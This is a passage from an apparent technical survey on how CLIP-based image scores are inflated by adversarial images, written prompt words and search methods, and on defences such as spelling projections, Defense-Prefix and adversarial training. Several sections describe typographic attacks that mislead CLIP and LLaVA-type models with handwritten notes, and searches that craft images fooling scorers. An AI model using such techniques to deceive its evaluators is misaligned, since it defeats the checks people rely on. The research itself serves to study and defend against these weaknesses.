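Only differences between Elo ratings mean anything. If method A has rating $R_A$ and method B has rating $R_B$, the expected share of wins for A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has this sign reversed, but its conclusions only make sense if a higher rating is better.) The ratings then give these win rates:

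| Comparison | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance | 62% | 71% |
| Classifier-free guidance against unguided | 78% | 73% |
| CLIP guidance against unguided | 69% | 52% |

The CLIP score ranked the guided methods in the opposite order from the human raters. A 62% win rate is a moderate lead, but ties make it look smaller than it is. If raters had called 30% of the pairs a tie, for example, classifier-free guidance would have won about 67% of the rest.

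The paper doesn't specify whether there were 1,000 comparisons for each pair of methods or 1,000 across all three pairs. Even if each pair had only a third of them, chance would rarely shift a result by more than about 5 points, so only the 52% result could plausibly be due to chance.

CLIP guidance did improve caption match, as intended. People thought its pictures matched the caption better than unguided ones 69% of the time, so part of the rise in CLIP score reflected a real improvement. CLIP guidance gained about 136 Elo points on caption match, more than three fifths of what classifier-free guidance gained. On photorealism, it gained 15 points, while classifier-free guidance gained 171.

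Another comparison in the paper supports the result for classifier-free guidance. It covered the full model and a version with 300 million parameters, each with and without guidance. By the same conversion, raters preferred the full model's guided pictures to its unguided ones about 72% of the time for caption match and 71% for photorealism. They also preferred the small model with guidance to the full model without it about 64% of the time for caption match.

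Crowson and colleagues found the opposite preference about CLIP guidance with their 12 mostly artistic prompts. OpenAI's test had far more comparisons, but it used MS-COCO captions, which describe ordinary photographs, so its results are weak evidence about requests for paintings.

### A different CLIP had checked the pictures

GLIDE used different CLIP models for guidance and scoring. A noise-aware ViT-L guided the 64 by 64 pixel images, while the scores came from the public ViT-B/16, which was not trained on noisy images and takes a larger input. The public model was a held-out scorer by the usual definition. Images made with CLIP guidance still scored better on it, but human raters did not prefer them.

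The two models learned the same task, and half of the guide's main training data came from the collection used to train the public model. Researchers had known since 2013 that pictures made to fool one image classifier often fool another trained on similar data, even one with a different architecture. The two models could also share CLIP's known weakness at judging how objects are arranged, in which case a jumbled picture that clearly shows every object in the caption would score well with both.

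Later work nevertheless used a second CLIP as a safeguard. Shen and colleagues guided an ImageNet diffusion model with the public ViT-B/16 and scored the images with the public ViT-L/14, explicitly to avoid rewarding adversarial images. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 24.3 to 25.9 for four others. All five methods used the same guide, so any inflation may have been similar for all of them, and the ranking could well be right. This reasoning doesn't apply to a comparison like GLIDE's, where one method used CLIP and the other didn't. In the comparison of FuseDream with older generators, the held-out scorer was more useful because it came from a different group and had a different design and training data.

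### What could explain the disagreement

GLIDE's human evaluation shows that the CLIP score and people rank the two methods differently, but it doesn't show why. Liu and colleagues' altered photograph is direct evidence of an adversarial image, because its score rose while its content stayed the same. Nichol and colleagues did not isolate a pattern that raised the score without adding anything people recognized as part of the caption. They could have looked for one by checking whether the extra score from CLIP guidance remained after random augmentation, the idea behind AugCLIP.

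The scores and the ratings also come from different pictures. The CLIP scores are for 64 by 64 pixel pictures at many guidance scales, and the ratings are for enlarged pictures at one scale per method. If the upsampler smoothed away an adversarial pattern, the raters never saw it. Raters had also already chosen 2.0 as the best scale for CLIP guidance. Higher scales raise the CLIP score further, but raters liked them no better, so the gap between score and judgment is probably wider at those scales than in the final test.

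The raters' preference for classifier-free guidance on caption match may partly reflect realism. In the comparison with reranked DALL-E, blurring GLIDE's pictures hardly changed what they showed, but it lowered GLIDE's score by about 200 Elo points on photorealism and about 60 on caption match. If realism affects caption ratings at that rate, the 156-point difference in photorealism between the two kinds of guidance would account for about 47 points, a little over half, of classifier-free guidance's 82-point lead on caption match. This estimate is rough, partly because blur can also hide details that the caption mentions. But it suggests that people may have seen the two methods as fairly close on caption match alone, with classifier-free guidance slightly ahead. The CLIP score, which puts CLIP guidance far ahead, would still be wrong. The same reasoning hardly affects the gain of CLIP guidance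 over no guidance, because those two methods were almost equal in realism.

Human raters might also prefer classifier-free guidance because it draws on everything a 3.5-billion-parameter model has learned about pictures and captions, while CLIP guidance depends on a separate, much smaller network that takes only 64 by 64 pixel images as input. Nichol and colleagues mention this as a general advantage of the classifier-free method. A weaker guide would produce images that match their captions less well, even without any adversarial effect. That would not explain the high CLIP score, so some form of overfitting to CLIP remains the most likely explanation for the score.

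A picture can overfit to a scorer without hidden patterns, by visibly exaggerating what the scorer responds to. Classifier-free guidance can cause this. Nichol and colleagues used it for the rest of their pictures, and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion later adopted it (*Generative Models*, 2026). *Guidance Matters* (2026) raised the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 in Stable Diffusion XL, a successor of Stable Diffusion. Most of the automatic measures it tried kept rising, although the colours became too strong and visible flaws appeared. For "An astronaut riding a horse", a version of CLIP further trained on human preferences gave the pictures 31.45 at scale 5.5 and 32.60 at scale 20.

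None of those steps used a gradient from the scorer. *Guidance Matters* also presents a new guidance method that randomly drops words from the prompt to create a weaker prediction to steer away from. The paper reports that this method raised the preference scores substantially but did not make better pictures than ordinary classifier-free guidance.

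## Prompt words written into the picture

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) gave VQGAN+CLIP the prompt "peas" and got a picture of peas with letters from the word among them. Pictures for "time", "focus" and "police" also contained letters from their prompts, though none of the prompts asked for writing. The letters appeared because VQGAN+CLIP optimizes CLIP similarity, which written words can greatly raise.

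The letters are visible to anyone, unlike the pixel changes that raised a photograph's score in the FuseDream experiment. But augmentation is probably a weaker defence against letters than against those pixel changes, because a word that has been shifted, tilted or recoloured is still the same word and should keep most of its effect.

### Why writing raises the score

CLIP's training rewards the use of any clue that helps match a picture to its caption. If a photograph shows a tin labelled "peas" and the caption mentions peas, reading the label may be enough to match them. Materzyńska and colleagues suspect that CLIP confuses written words with the things they name because the text on products, signs and labels so often names what is beside it.

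*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often web captions repeat the writing in their pictures. The researchers ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion captioned pictures from LAION-2B, a public collection that many later CLIP models trained on. Writing appeared in 54.6% of the pictures, and about a third of all the pictures shared at least one written word with their caption. Overall, 15.4% of caption words appeared exactly in the picture, or 30.5% when the researchers allowed for small recognition errors.

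They also tested how much the shared words contribute to CLIP similarity. Pictures with writing had an average similarity of 0.336 with their captions. Painting out the words that also appeared in the caption lowered the average to 0.299. Painting out areas copied from the layout of other pictures' words left it at 0.334, so nearly all of the fall came from losing the words and not from the damage to the picture. At the maximum multiplier of 100 in CLIP's training, and if the other captions' cosines stay the same, the shared words make the true caption more probable relative to each of them by a factor of about

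$$e^{100 \times (0.334 - 0.299)} \approx 33$$

CLIP can give a high score to a picture that contains nothing but a word. Lin and colleagues printed single words on plain backgrounds and used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each picture with its word as text. The average similarity was 0.317, a CLIPScore of about 0.79. LAION pictures without any writing averaged 0.322 with their captions. The comparison is loose, since one figure is for single words and the other for whole captions, but it suggests that a picture of the written prompt can score about as well as a picture of what the prompt describes.

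LAION-2B isn't the data that OpenAI used to train CLIP, and its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. This filtering resembles CLIP reranking applied to training data, and it favours pictures that contain words from their captions. In Conceptual 12M, a web collection built without CLIP, only 6.2% of caption words appeared exactly in the picture, and 16.8% with the allowance for errors. The two collections differ in other ways too, but the CLIP filter probably explains part of the gap. Even without such a filter, captions evidently repeat some of the writing in web pictures.

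Lin and colleagues tested how training is affected when caption words also appear in the pictures. They trained small CLIP models on selections of 3 million pairs from LAION-2B. A model trained on random pairs recognized the object in 20.4% of ImageNet photographs. A model trained on pictures that contained writing, but no words from their captions, reached 19.3%. When every caption word appeared in its picture, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Models trained on such captions could still match written words to text, so they had learned to read but learned little about what things look like.

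### Neurons that respond to things and their names

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond both to a thing and to its written name. They called these multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person, such as the actress Halle Berry. One neuron in CLIP responds to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a comic, and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

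If a picture of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" activate the same neuron, both push CLIP's image vector in a similar direction. Writing "spider" in an image can then raise the image's similarity to a prompt about a spider, even if the image doesn't show one.

This also allows typographic attacks, in which someone changes how CLIP classifies an image by placing words in it. In the best-known example, reported by The Decoder, researchers put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Materzyńska and colleagues give the word as "iPad". OpenAI pointed out that the attack requires only pen and paper.

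Goh and colleagues measured the effect by printing a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Without the text, a simple classifier built on CLIP's features labeled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. With the text added, it classified 95.4% as waste containers when the text was "trash", 62.2% as great white sharks when it was "shark", and 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow". The researchers had searched for texts that worked well, so an average word would probably succeed less often. The "meow" result shows that CLIP responds to a word's associations as well as to category names, since "meow" isn't the name of the category.

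### Separating spelling from sight

Materzyńska and colleagues tested how closely CLIP links a written word to its meaning. They left out the text encoder and compared photographs with pictures of words, such as a photograph of a playground and the word "playground" on a white background. On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the right word had the highest similarity 15.58% of the time, compared with 0.27% for guessing. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the figure was 10.58%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Both results are well above chance but much lower than those for photographs and ordinary text, which were 37.25% on Places365 and 56.72% on ImageNet.

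CLIP can also recognize written strings that have no meaning. When the researchers used it to match pictures of 20,000 strings of three to eight random letters with the right text, it succeeded 61.77% of the time, compared with 76.38% for 20,000 real words. CLIP is unlikely to have seen most of the random strings in training, so it must encode letters at least partly separately from the meaning of words. This raised the possibility of removing the spelling information from CLIP's encodings and keeping the rest.

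To do this, they trained a matrix $W$ that projects CLIP's vectors of 512 numbers onto a smaller set of directions. The similarity then becomes

$$s_W(T, I) = \cos\big(W f_{\text{text}}(T),\; W f_{\text{image}}(I)\big)$$

Training leaves CLIP unchanged. The training data are ImageNet photographs and their labels, pictures of words or random strings, and copies of the photographs with those strings printed on them. To remove spelling, training adjusts one matrix so that the projected vector of a photograph with printed text moves towards those of the plain photograph and its label, and away from that of the printed string. A second matrix, trained with roughly the opposite aims, keeps spelling and removes the rest.

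Both matrices also need the penalty

$$\|\mathbb{I} - W W^\top\|$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is the identity matrix. It keeps the chosen directions at right angles to one another and prevents $W$ from stretching them. Without the penalty, the projection that removes spelling recognized only 12.89% of ImageNet photographs, and pictures made with it collapsed into a single red pattern.

| Test | CLIP | Projection that keeps spelling (64 directions) | Projection that removes spelling (256 directions) |
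|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an ImageNet photograph | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Recognizing it with a random string printed on it | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Matching a picture of a real word to its text | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Matching a picture of a nonsense string to its text | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |

The second projection removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to match written words with text, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 6 points. The printed strings still lowered the projected model's accuracy by almost 10 points, compared with nearly 24 for unmodified CLIP.

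### Counting the words in generated pictures

The researchers then guided VQGAN with ordinary CLIP and with each projection, making 1,000 pictures from real English words and 1,000 from nonsense strings. A text-recognition program searched the pictures for writing. A detection counted if the recognized word covered more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

This rule accepts loose spelling matches, so reading "cup" in a picture for "focus" could count as a detection. But the rule excludes a perfectly spelled word that covers only 5% of the picture. The detection rate therefore doesn't measure the share of pictures in which the prompt was legible.

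Detections differed by 25.43% between ordinary CLIP and the projection that keeps spelling, and by 54.92% between the two projections. Neither figure directly compares ordinary CLIP with the projection that removes spelling, the comparison that matters most for VQGAN+CLIP. The paper's text also doesn't specify whether the differences are percentage points or relative changes. If they are points, removing spelling lowered ordinary CLIP's detection rate by 29.49 points, and at least 29% of the ordinary VQGAN+CLIP pictures must have contained a detection. If they are reductions relative to the projection that keeps spelling, removing spelling cut ordinary CLIP's detections by about 40%. On either reading, many of the letters appeared because they raised the score.

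The difference between the projections was larger for real words than for nonsense strings. With ordinary CLIP, nonsense prompts were more likely to produce writing, possibly because they don't describe anything else to draw.

The projection didn't remove writing completely. Some pictures still contained the prompt or a few of its letters. Others had a writing-like texture that resembled Asian scripts more than the Latin alphabet.

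Materzyńska and colleagues also tested the projection on 180 photographs of 20 kinds of object, each with one of eight misleading words attached. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of the photographs without the projection and 77.2% with it. They had trained the projection only on computer-printed text, so it also worked on writing unlike its training examples.

### Changing the prompt instead

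*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) changes only the prompt, not how CLIP processes images. The method inserts an invented word before the object's name, as in "a photo of a ___ dog". The word is a vector with no spelling, and training adjusts it until the phrase matches pictures of dogs but no longer matches the written word "dog".

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

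$$L = L_{\text{defense}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defense loss is low when CLIP correctly classifies photographs that have a wrong label printed on them. The identity loss is low when the invented word leaves the results for ordinary photographs unchanged. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on ten collections of ordinary photographs fell from 60.91% to 55.43%.

Trained with both losses, Defense-Prefix lowered accuracy only slightly on those collections, where CLIP alone reached 61.55%. The projection that removes spelling reached 49.50%, a much larger drop than on ImageNet alone. On three sets of real photographs with misleading labels, CLIP averaged 46.82%, the projection 63.61% and Defense-Prefix 64.52%. The projection did better than Defense-Prefix on the photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had taken, with 77.78% against 71.93%.

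Azuma and Matsui also used their prefix with VQGAN+CLIP. With ordinary prompts, the pictures for "peas", "corn" and "flower" had those words written in them. Adding the prefix kept the right subjects in the pictures, but the writing was now nonsense letters. They give only examples and don't report how often this happened.

Spelling the prompt apparently no longer improved the search's score, but drawing something like letters still did. Packaging may explain this. If many photographs of peas on the web show printed packets, then peas often appear with lettering in CLIP's training data, whatever the letters spell. That would also fit the text-like textures left by the spelling projection, but neither paper tested it.

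### Scrambling the words and scoring again

Written words can also distort CLIPScore when nobody has optimized the pictures for it. In *TIKZERO*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) compared programs that draw scientific figures from captions by writing code in TikZ, a language for drawing such figures. They had trained one of these programs, AutomaTikZ v2, for comparison. It receives the caption as text and can easily copy phrases from it. TikZero first turns the caption into the kind of vectors that an image encoder produces, which makes exact copying harder.

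AutomaTikZ v2 had a higher CLIPScore, and the researchers suspected that copied text was the reason. They replaced every letter in the figures with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "peas" became "crnf". The layout stayed the same, but the words no longer matched the caption. They scored the figures before and after the change with SigLIP, a CLIP-type model that learned by judging each picture-text pair separately instead of comparing all the captions in a batch.

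| Program | Score (×100) | Score after scrambling | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| TikZero, trained with cosine distance | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |
| TikZero, trained with squared error | 10.6 | 8.2 | 78% |
| TikZero+, which also receives the caption as text | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |

Scrambling reduced the rival's lead over the cosine version of TikZero from 5.7 points to 0.8 and put the rival slightly behind the other version. Belouadi and colleagues conclude that the lead came mainly from copied text.

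Figures made by people kept 50.8% of their score, almost the same share as those of AutomaTikZ v2. A program that keeps a much higher share may be leaving out labels that a good figure needs. Thirteen people also chose the best and worst match out of four figures for 100 captions. On a scale from −1 to 1, AutomaTikZ v2 averaged −0.18 and TikZero −0.25. People still slightly preferred AutomaTikZ v2, so some of the text it copied may have been useful. GPT-4o ranked first with people, and with SigLIP both before and after scrambling, though the copied words exaggerated its lead in score.

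The same check could measure how much writing adds to a CLIP-guided picture's score. It is easy for TikZ figures because the words are in the code. For ordinary pictures, a researcher would have to find the words with text recognition and paint them out, as Lin and colleagues did. Their control, painting out similar areas elsewhere, would also be useful because any damage to a picture might lower its score. Text recognition may miss badly formed letters, so the check would tend to underestimate the effect of writing.

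With ordinary CLIP, even random noise can get most of a typical similarity score, so the fall in points is more informative than the share of the score that remains. In the LAION test, painting out shared words left 89% of the original similarity, but this doesn't mean the loss was small.

### When written words are a fair answer

A picture of a stop sign should normally contain the word "STOP", and one of a Snickers bar should usually show the name on the wrapper. DALL-E's neon sign reading "backprop" was correct because the caption specified that text. A scorer that ignores spelling would miss part of what these prompts require. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about slogans and logos, which often consist of writing.

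A user who enters the prompt "peas" hasn't asked for the word to appear in the picture. But if the picture also shows recognizable peas, it isn't clearly an adversarial image, because people can see the subject and the writing only raises the CLIP score above what the drawing would get without it. The image becomes adversarial when the word replaces the subject, as on a blank page with "peas" printed on it.

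Abstract prompts are harder to judge. Materzyńska and colleagues used words such as "economics" and "ordinary", and a picture for these words might mean little to a viewer without writing. Writing the letters is arguably the best possible answer to a random string such as "vfnpcd", so a high detection rate on nonsense prompts is weak evidence of a fault. The results for real words are more relevant.

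The results of the scrambling test also depend on the prompts. Making the words unreadable should lower the score considerably for prompts that call for posters, signs and diagrams, but very little for prompts that describe animals and landscapes. Comparing the drop with that of real pictures for the same prompts, as Belouadi and colleagues did, helps distinguish ordinary labels from words that a generator has added to raise the score.

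### Newer CLIP-type models

Newer models can still mistake a written word for the thing it names. For *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), nine people photographed objects next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word, producing 1,162 pictures. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, first with the writing visible and then with it covered. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the visible word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

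| Model | Training data | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored below the 50% that guessing would give, so it matched the written word more often than the object. The other models in the table did better, but all lost at least 17 points.

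Models trained on LAION-2B resisted the notes better than OpenAI's, although Lin and colleagues had found that one of the LAION-2B models gave pictures of single words a higher similarity, 0.368 against 0.317 for OpenAI's. Those pictures showed only a word on a plain background, whereas in the photographs the word competed with an object. A model can read the word well and still give the object more weight.

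Choosing training data with CLIP seems to make models easier to mislead with written words. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on different selections from CommonPool, a collection of web pictures. When a misleading word was visible, the model trained on the unfiltered collection identified the object correctly 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on image-caption pairs selected by CLIP similarity. This fits the finding that CLIP filtering favours pictures that contain words from their captions.

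The weakness also affects systems that use a CLIP-type model to process images. *SCAM* tests language models that answer questions about pictures, including two versions of LLaVA with the same OpenAI image encoder. Accuracy fell to 58.4% for the version with 7 billion parameters but only to 84.9% for the one with 34 billion, possibly because a larger language model is better at separating the object from the note. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that the problem extends to robot-control models that use SigLIP.

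In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from different areas of a picture. Some heads in the last layers responded to pictures that had little in common except writing. The researchers stopped these heads from using information from any area of the picture and left the rest of the network unchanged.

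They tested five models trained on LAION-2B with the labelled objects that Materzyńska and colleagues had photographed. Switching off the heads raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4%, compared with 67.8% for Defense-Prefix. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by one point, from 81.5% to 80.5%. A second version switches off each head only when its response to a picture is unusually strong. This reduced the loss on ordinary photographs to 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on the labelled objects to 76.8%. All of these tests measured classification, so they don't show whether switching off the same heads would stop CLIP guidance from writing the prompt into the picture.

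## CLIPAG and later experiments: whether the fault lies in CLIP or in the search

In 2021, programs that used CLIP to guide individual pixels, without a generator or augmentation, tended to produce unrecognizable pictures with high CLIP scores. The fault could lie in CLIP, if its gradient points mostly to changes that mean nothing to people, or in the search, which can set every pixel separately and so build up fine detail that no photograph contains. Retraining CLIP should give recognizable pictures from the same search if CLIP is at fault, while changing the search should be enough if the fault lies there. Researchers have tried both approaches since 2023.

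### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches a model on images altered to fool it. Researchers had long used it on image classifiers and noticed a side effect. The gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like noise, but the gradient of an adversarially trained one often resembles the thing named. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, applied the method to CLIP:

1. The program takes a batch of captioned pictures.
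2. For each picture it looks for a small change that lowers the similarity to the caption as much as possible. It takes five gradient steps and keeps the total length of the change at or below 1.5, which is about 1/255 per colour value.
3. It adjusts the image encoder so that the altered pictures match their own captions again and other captions less well. The text encoder stays fixed.
4. It repeats this with new pictures, computing each change against the updated encoder.

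Leaving out the comparison with other captions, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(I,T)} \; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} s_\theta(T, I + \delta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the image encoder's adjustable numbers. For a small change, the worst $\delta$ points directly against the gradient, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} s(T, I+\delta) \approx s(T, I) - \epsilon \, \|\nabla_I \, s(T, I)\|$$

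Training therefore rewards similarity to the true caption and penalizes a long gradient. In the made-up example of the altered photograph, each of the 150,528 colour values had a gradient of 0.0005, so the full gradient has a length of about 0.19. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, the penalty is 0.29, nearly as large as the cosine of a good match.

The encoder can stay sensitive to a feature only if the feature helps enough with matching captions to outweigh the penalty. The outline of a dog's ear probably helps enough, but a faint pixel pattern that happened to go with dogs in the training data probably doesn't, since a tiny change can erase it. The gradient therefore mostly reflects features like the ear's outline, so following it draws ears. This makes the side effect plausible but doesn't prove that it must occur.

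Ganz and Elad also tried averaging ordinary CLIP's output over noisy copies of a picture, without retraining the model. This made the gradients more recognizable, but less so than adversarial training did.

### Pictures without a generator

CLIPAG is the retrained model, a ViT-B/32. To make a picture with it, the program samples many blurry patches of colour from a simple statistical model of 16 by 16 pixel images. It enlarges them, keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the prompt, and changes its pixels over 1,000 steps. No generator restricts the result, though each step averages over augmented copies of the image.

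The samples show recognizable villages, waterfalls and harbours. On 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, the method reached an FID of 42.3, worse than DALL-E's 27.5 and GLIDE's 12.2. Its Inception Score of 18.7 was slightly better than DALL-E's 17.9. Ganz and Elad suspect that the FID was poor because CLIPAG tends to produce colourful, cartoon-like pictures. Some samples also contain attempts to spell words from the prompt, such as "fiesta" and "tower". Adversarial training was unlikely to prevent this, because it protects only against changes much smaller than a written word.

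Retraining CLIP solved only part of the problem. In the follow-up *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) gave a larger model the CLIPAG training and measured an FID of 47.6 with augmentation and 82.0 without it.

The follow-up also trains CLIP on images produced by the search. During training, the program starts from random pixels, takes 50 gradient steps towards a caption, and updates the encoder to score the result below the real picture. The resulting model, CLIP-JEM, is the same size and reached an FID of 26.7 without augmentation. Adversarial training makes the encoder insensitive to small changes around real photographs, while CLIP-JEM's extra training lowers the scores of pictures far from any photograph, where a pixel search starts and often ends.

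The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP-JEM had the highest CLIP score of the four sizes, 34.5, but by far the worst FID, 68.3. The CLIP model used for scoring was also a ViT-B/32. The largest version had a CLIP score of 33.5 and an FID of 23.4.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Ganz and Elad kept the changes in CLIPAG's training small because they worried that CLIP would lose much of what it had learned. They don't report how well the retrained model classifies ordinary photographs.

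Other adversarially trained versions of CLIP do lose accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found a loss on ImageNet and on 13 other datasets. The size of the loss depends on the training method, as another of their tests shows. They classified photographs as safe, unsafe or borderline by finding the most similar labelled photograph. Ordinary CLIP recognized 89.4% of the safe ones. A version trained to match altered ImageNet pictures to their labels recognized only 74.2%, while a version trained to give each altered picture the same vector that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one recognized 88.6%.

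### Direct Ascent Synthesis: the same CLIP with a different search

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, left CLIP unchanged and rewrote the picture as a sum of layers with different resolutions:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each layer $P_r$ has $r$ by $r$ pixels, with $r$ ranging from 1 to 224. The program enlarges all the layers to full size, adds them, and applies the tanh function to keep the colours in range. It adjusts all the layers at once over 100 steps to raise CLIP similarity. Each step averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise, and over three CLIP models, although Fort and Whitaker report that one model is enough.

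The finest layer could produce any picture by itself, so this search can reach everything that a plain pixel search can. The layers change which pictures it reaches first. A number in a coarse layer affects a whole block of pixels, so with simple enlargement, and ignoring the tanh, one step of size $\eta$ changes it by

$$\Delta P_r = \eta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{block}} \frac{\partial s}{\partial I_i}$$

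In a 7 by 7 layer, each block covers 1,024 pixels. If raising the red value helps everywhere in a block, the gradients add up and the block's value changes 1,024 times as much as a single pixel's would. If it helps at half the pixels and hurts equally at the others, as in a fine adversarial pattern, the gradients cancel and the block's value doesn't change. Broad areas of colour therefore form quickly, while fine patterns grow no faster than before.

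Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the method. Changing pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding augmentation and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers gave a natural-looking picture. Other samples show Cambridge on a winter night and volcanic eruptions in Iceland.

CLIP is the only part of this program that has learned what a volcano looks like. The layers only favour pictures in which neighbouring pixels are alike. The shapes, colours and lighting must therefore come from ordinary CLIP's gradient, which contains much more usable information than the noisy results of a plain pixel search suggest. When Fort and Whitaker started from a photograph's CLIP vector instead of a prompt, the search recovered the main objects, colours and overall layout from those 512 numbers.

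The evidence consists of sample pictures, without FID scores or human ratings. Fort and Whitaker point out that the detail in their pictures falls off towards finer scales, as it does in photographs, but the layers favour coarse detail, so this is weak evidence about CLIP. Quality varied between runs, and some CLIP models made particularly bad generators for no obvious reason, which is hard to explain if the search alone is at fault.

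Fort and Whitaker also had to add the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", with a negative weight between −0.3 and −0.6, to keep the search from spelling out the subject as text in the image.

### CLIPMasterPrints: one image for many prompts

Better gradients and a better search both help to avoid bad high-scoring images, but such images still exist. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that score highly for many unrelated texts at once. They raised the lowest similarity among the chosen texts:

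$$\max_I \; \min_k \; s(T_k, I)$$

They did this with three searches. The first started from random pixels and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps. The second started from an ordinary picture and could change each colour value by at most 15 out of 255. The third used no gradients. In each of 18,000 rounds, it drew about 31 latent codes, decoded them with Stable Diffusion's image decoder, and shifted its next draws towards those that scored best. It tried about 558,000 images in total.

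For the first test the texts were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, from the *Mona Lisa* to *Guernica*.

| Image | CLIP similarity to the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Each real painting, with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Search from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Search from an ordinary picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Search without gradients | 0.32 to 0.38 |

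The image from random pixels is unrecognizable to people, but it scored only 0.24 for the text "Random noise image", less than half its score for the *Mona Lisa*. The search without gradients did much worse, but its image still scored at least as high as every real painting for that painting's title.

Freiberger and colleagues then chose 25 ImageNet categories. The image from random pixels outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those categories, and the one found without gradients outscored 97.92%. CLIP's scores are wrong for these images however a search finds them, so misleading gradients can't be the whole problem. Finding them still takes effort, though, and reranking 512 pictures, as OpenAI did for DALL-E, is a far weaker search than comparing half a million and using each round's results to guide the next.

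A little geometry explains how one image can match ten paintings. If the cosines between pairs of $n$ text vectors average $\bar{c}$, no image can have an average similarity to the texts above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{c}}{n}}$$

For ten unrelated texts, with $\bar{c} = 0$, the limit is 0.32. An average of 0.54 requires $\bar{c}$ to be at least 0.21, so the vectors of the ten titles must share a common direction. Moving an image's vector in that direction raises its similarity to all ten titles at once.

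Freiberger and colleagues connect this to the modality gap. CLIP places its image vectors and text vectors in separate regions, which is one reason even a well-matched photograph scores only about 0.3. The gap leaves room for an unnatural image to lie closer to the texts than any photograph does. Moving the two regions partway towards each other made CLIP harder to fool but did not prevent it. The three images the researchers had already made for the 25 categories then outscored at most 3.2% of the photographs, but new images from searches against the adjusted scores outscored 39% to 63%.

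The effect of these images depends on the whole picture, so covering or cropping part of it weakens the effect. Scores averaged over random crops, such as AugCLIP, would probably be harder to raise artificially.

### Scores built from several descriptions

A score that uses many sentences might expose an adversarial image that fools CLIP for one sentence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (February 2026). They altered photographs of six kinds of animal to lower their similarity to a single sentence of the form "A photo of a platypus", then rescored them with two richer measures. One uses descriptions written by a language model, such as a platypus looking like a beaver with a duck's bill. The other compares such descriptions with separate crops of the photograph.

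The alteration lowered the original score for every photograph. It lowered the score based on descriptions for 64.8% of them, and the score based on descriptions and crops for 28.6%. The large drop from 64.8% to 28.6% suggests that the crops matter at least as much as the extra text.

These attacks push a picture away from its text, while CLIP guidance pulls a picture towards it, so the results may not apply to guidance. An image can move away from one description and stay close to others, but moving towards one description may well bring it closer to related ones too, as the results of Freiberger and colleagues suggest. They made an image that scored highly for half of the terms for kinds of dog in a dictionary database, and only slightly lower for most of the rest. The image from random pixels that targeted 25 ImageNet categories also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975.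 Several descriptions of the same subject may therefore offer little protection against an image that a search has pulled towards that subject.

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to improve adversarial training. They created adversarial images by attacking each image's average similarity to several descriptions, then trained CLIP on those images. Across 15 image datasets, accuracy under attack was on average at least 3.85 points higher than with earlier methods.

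### Adversarially trained CLIP as a scorer

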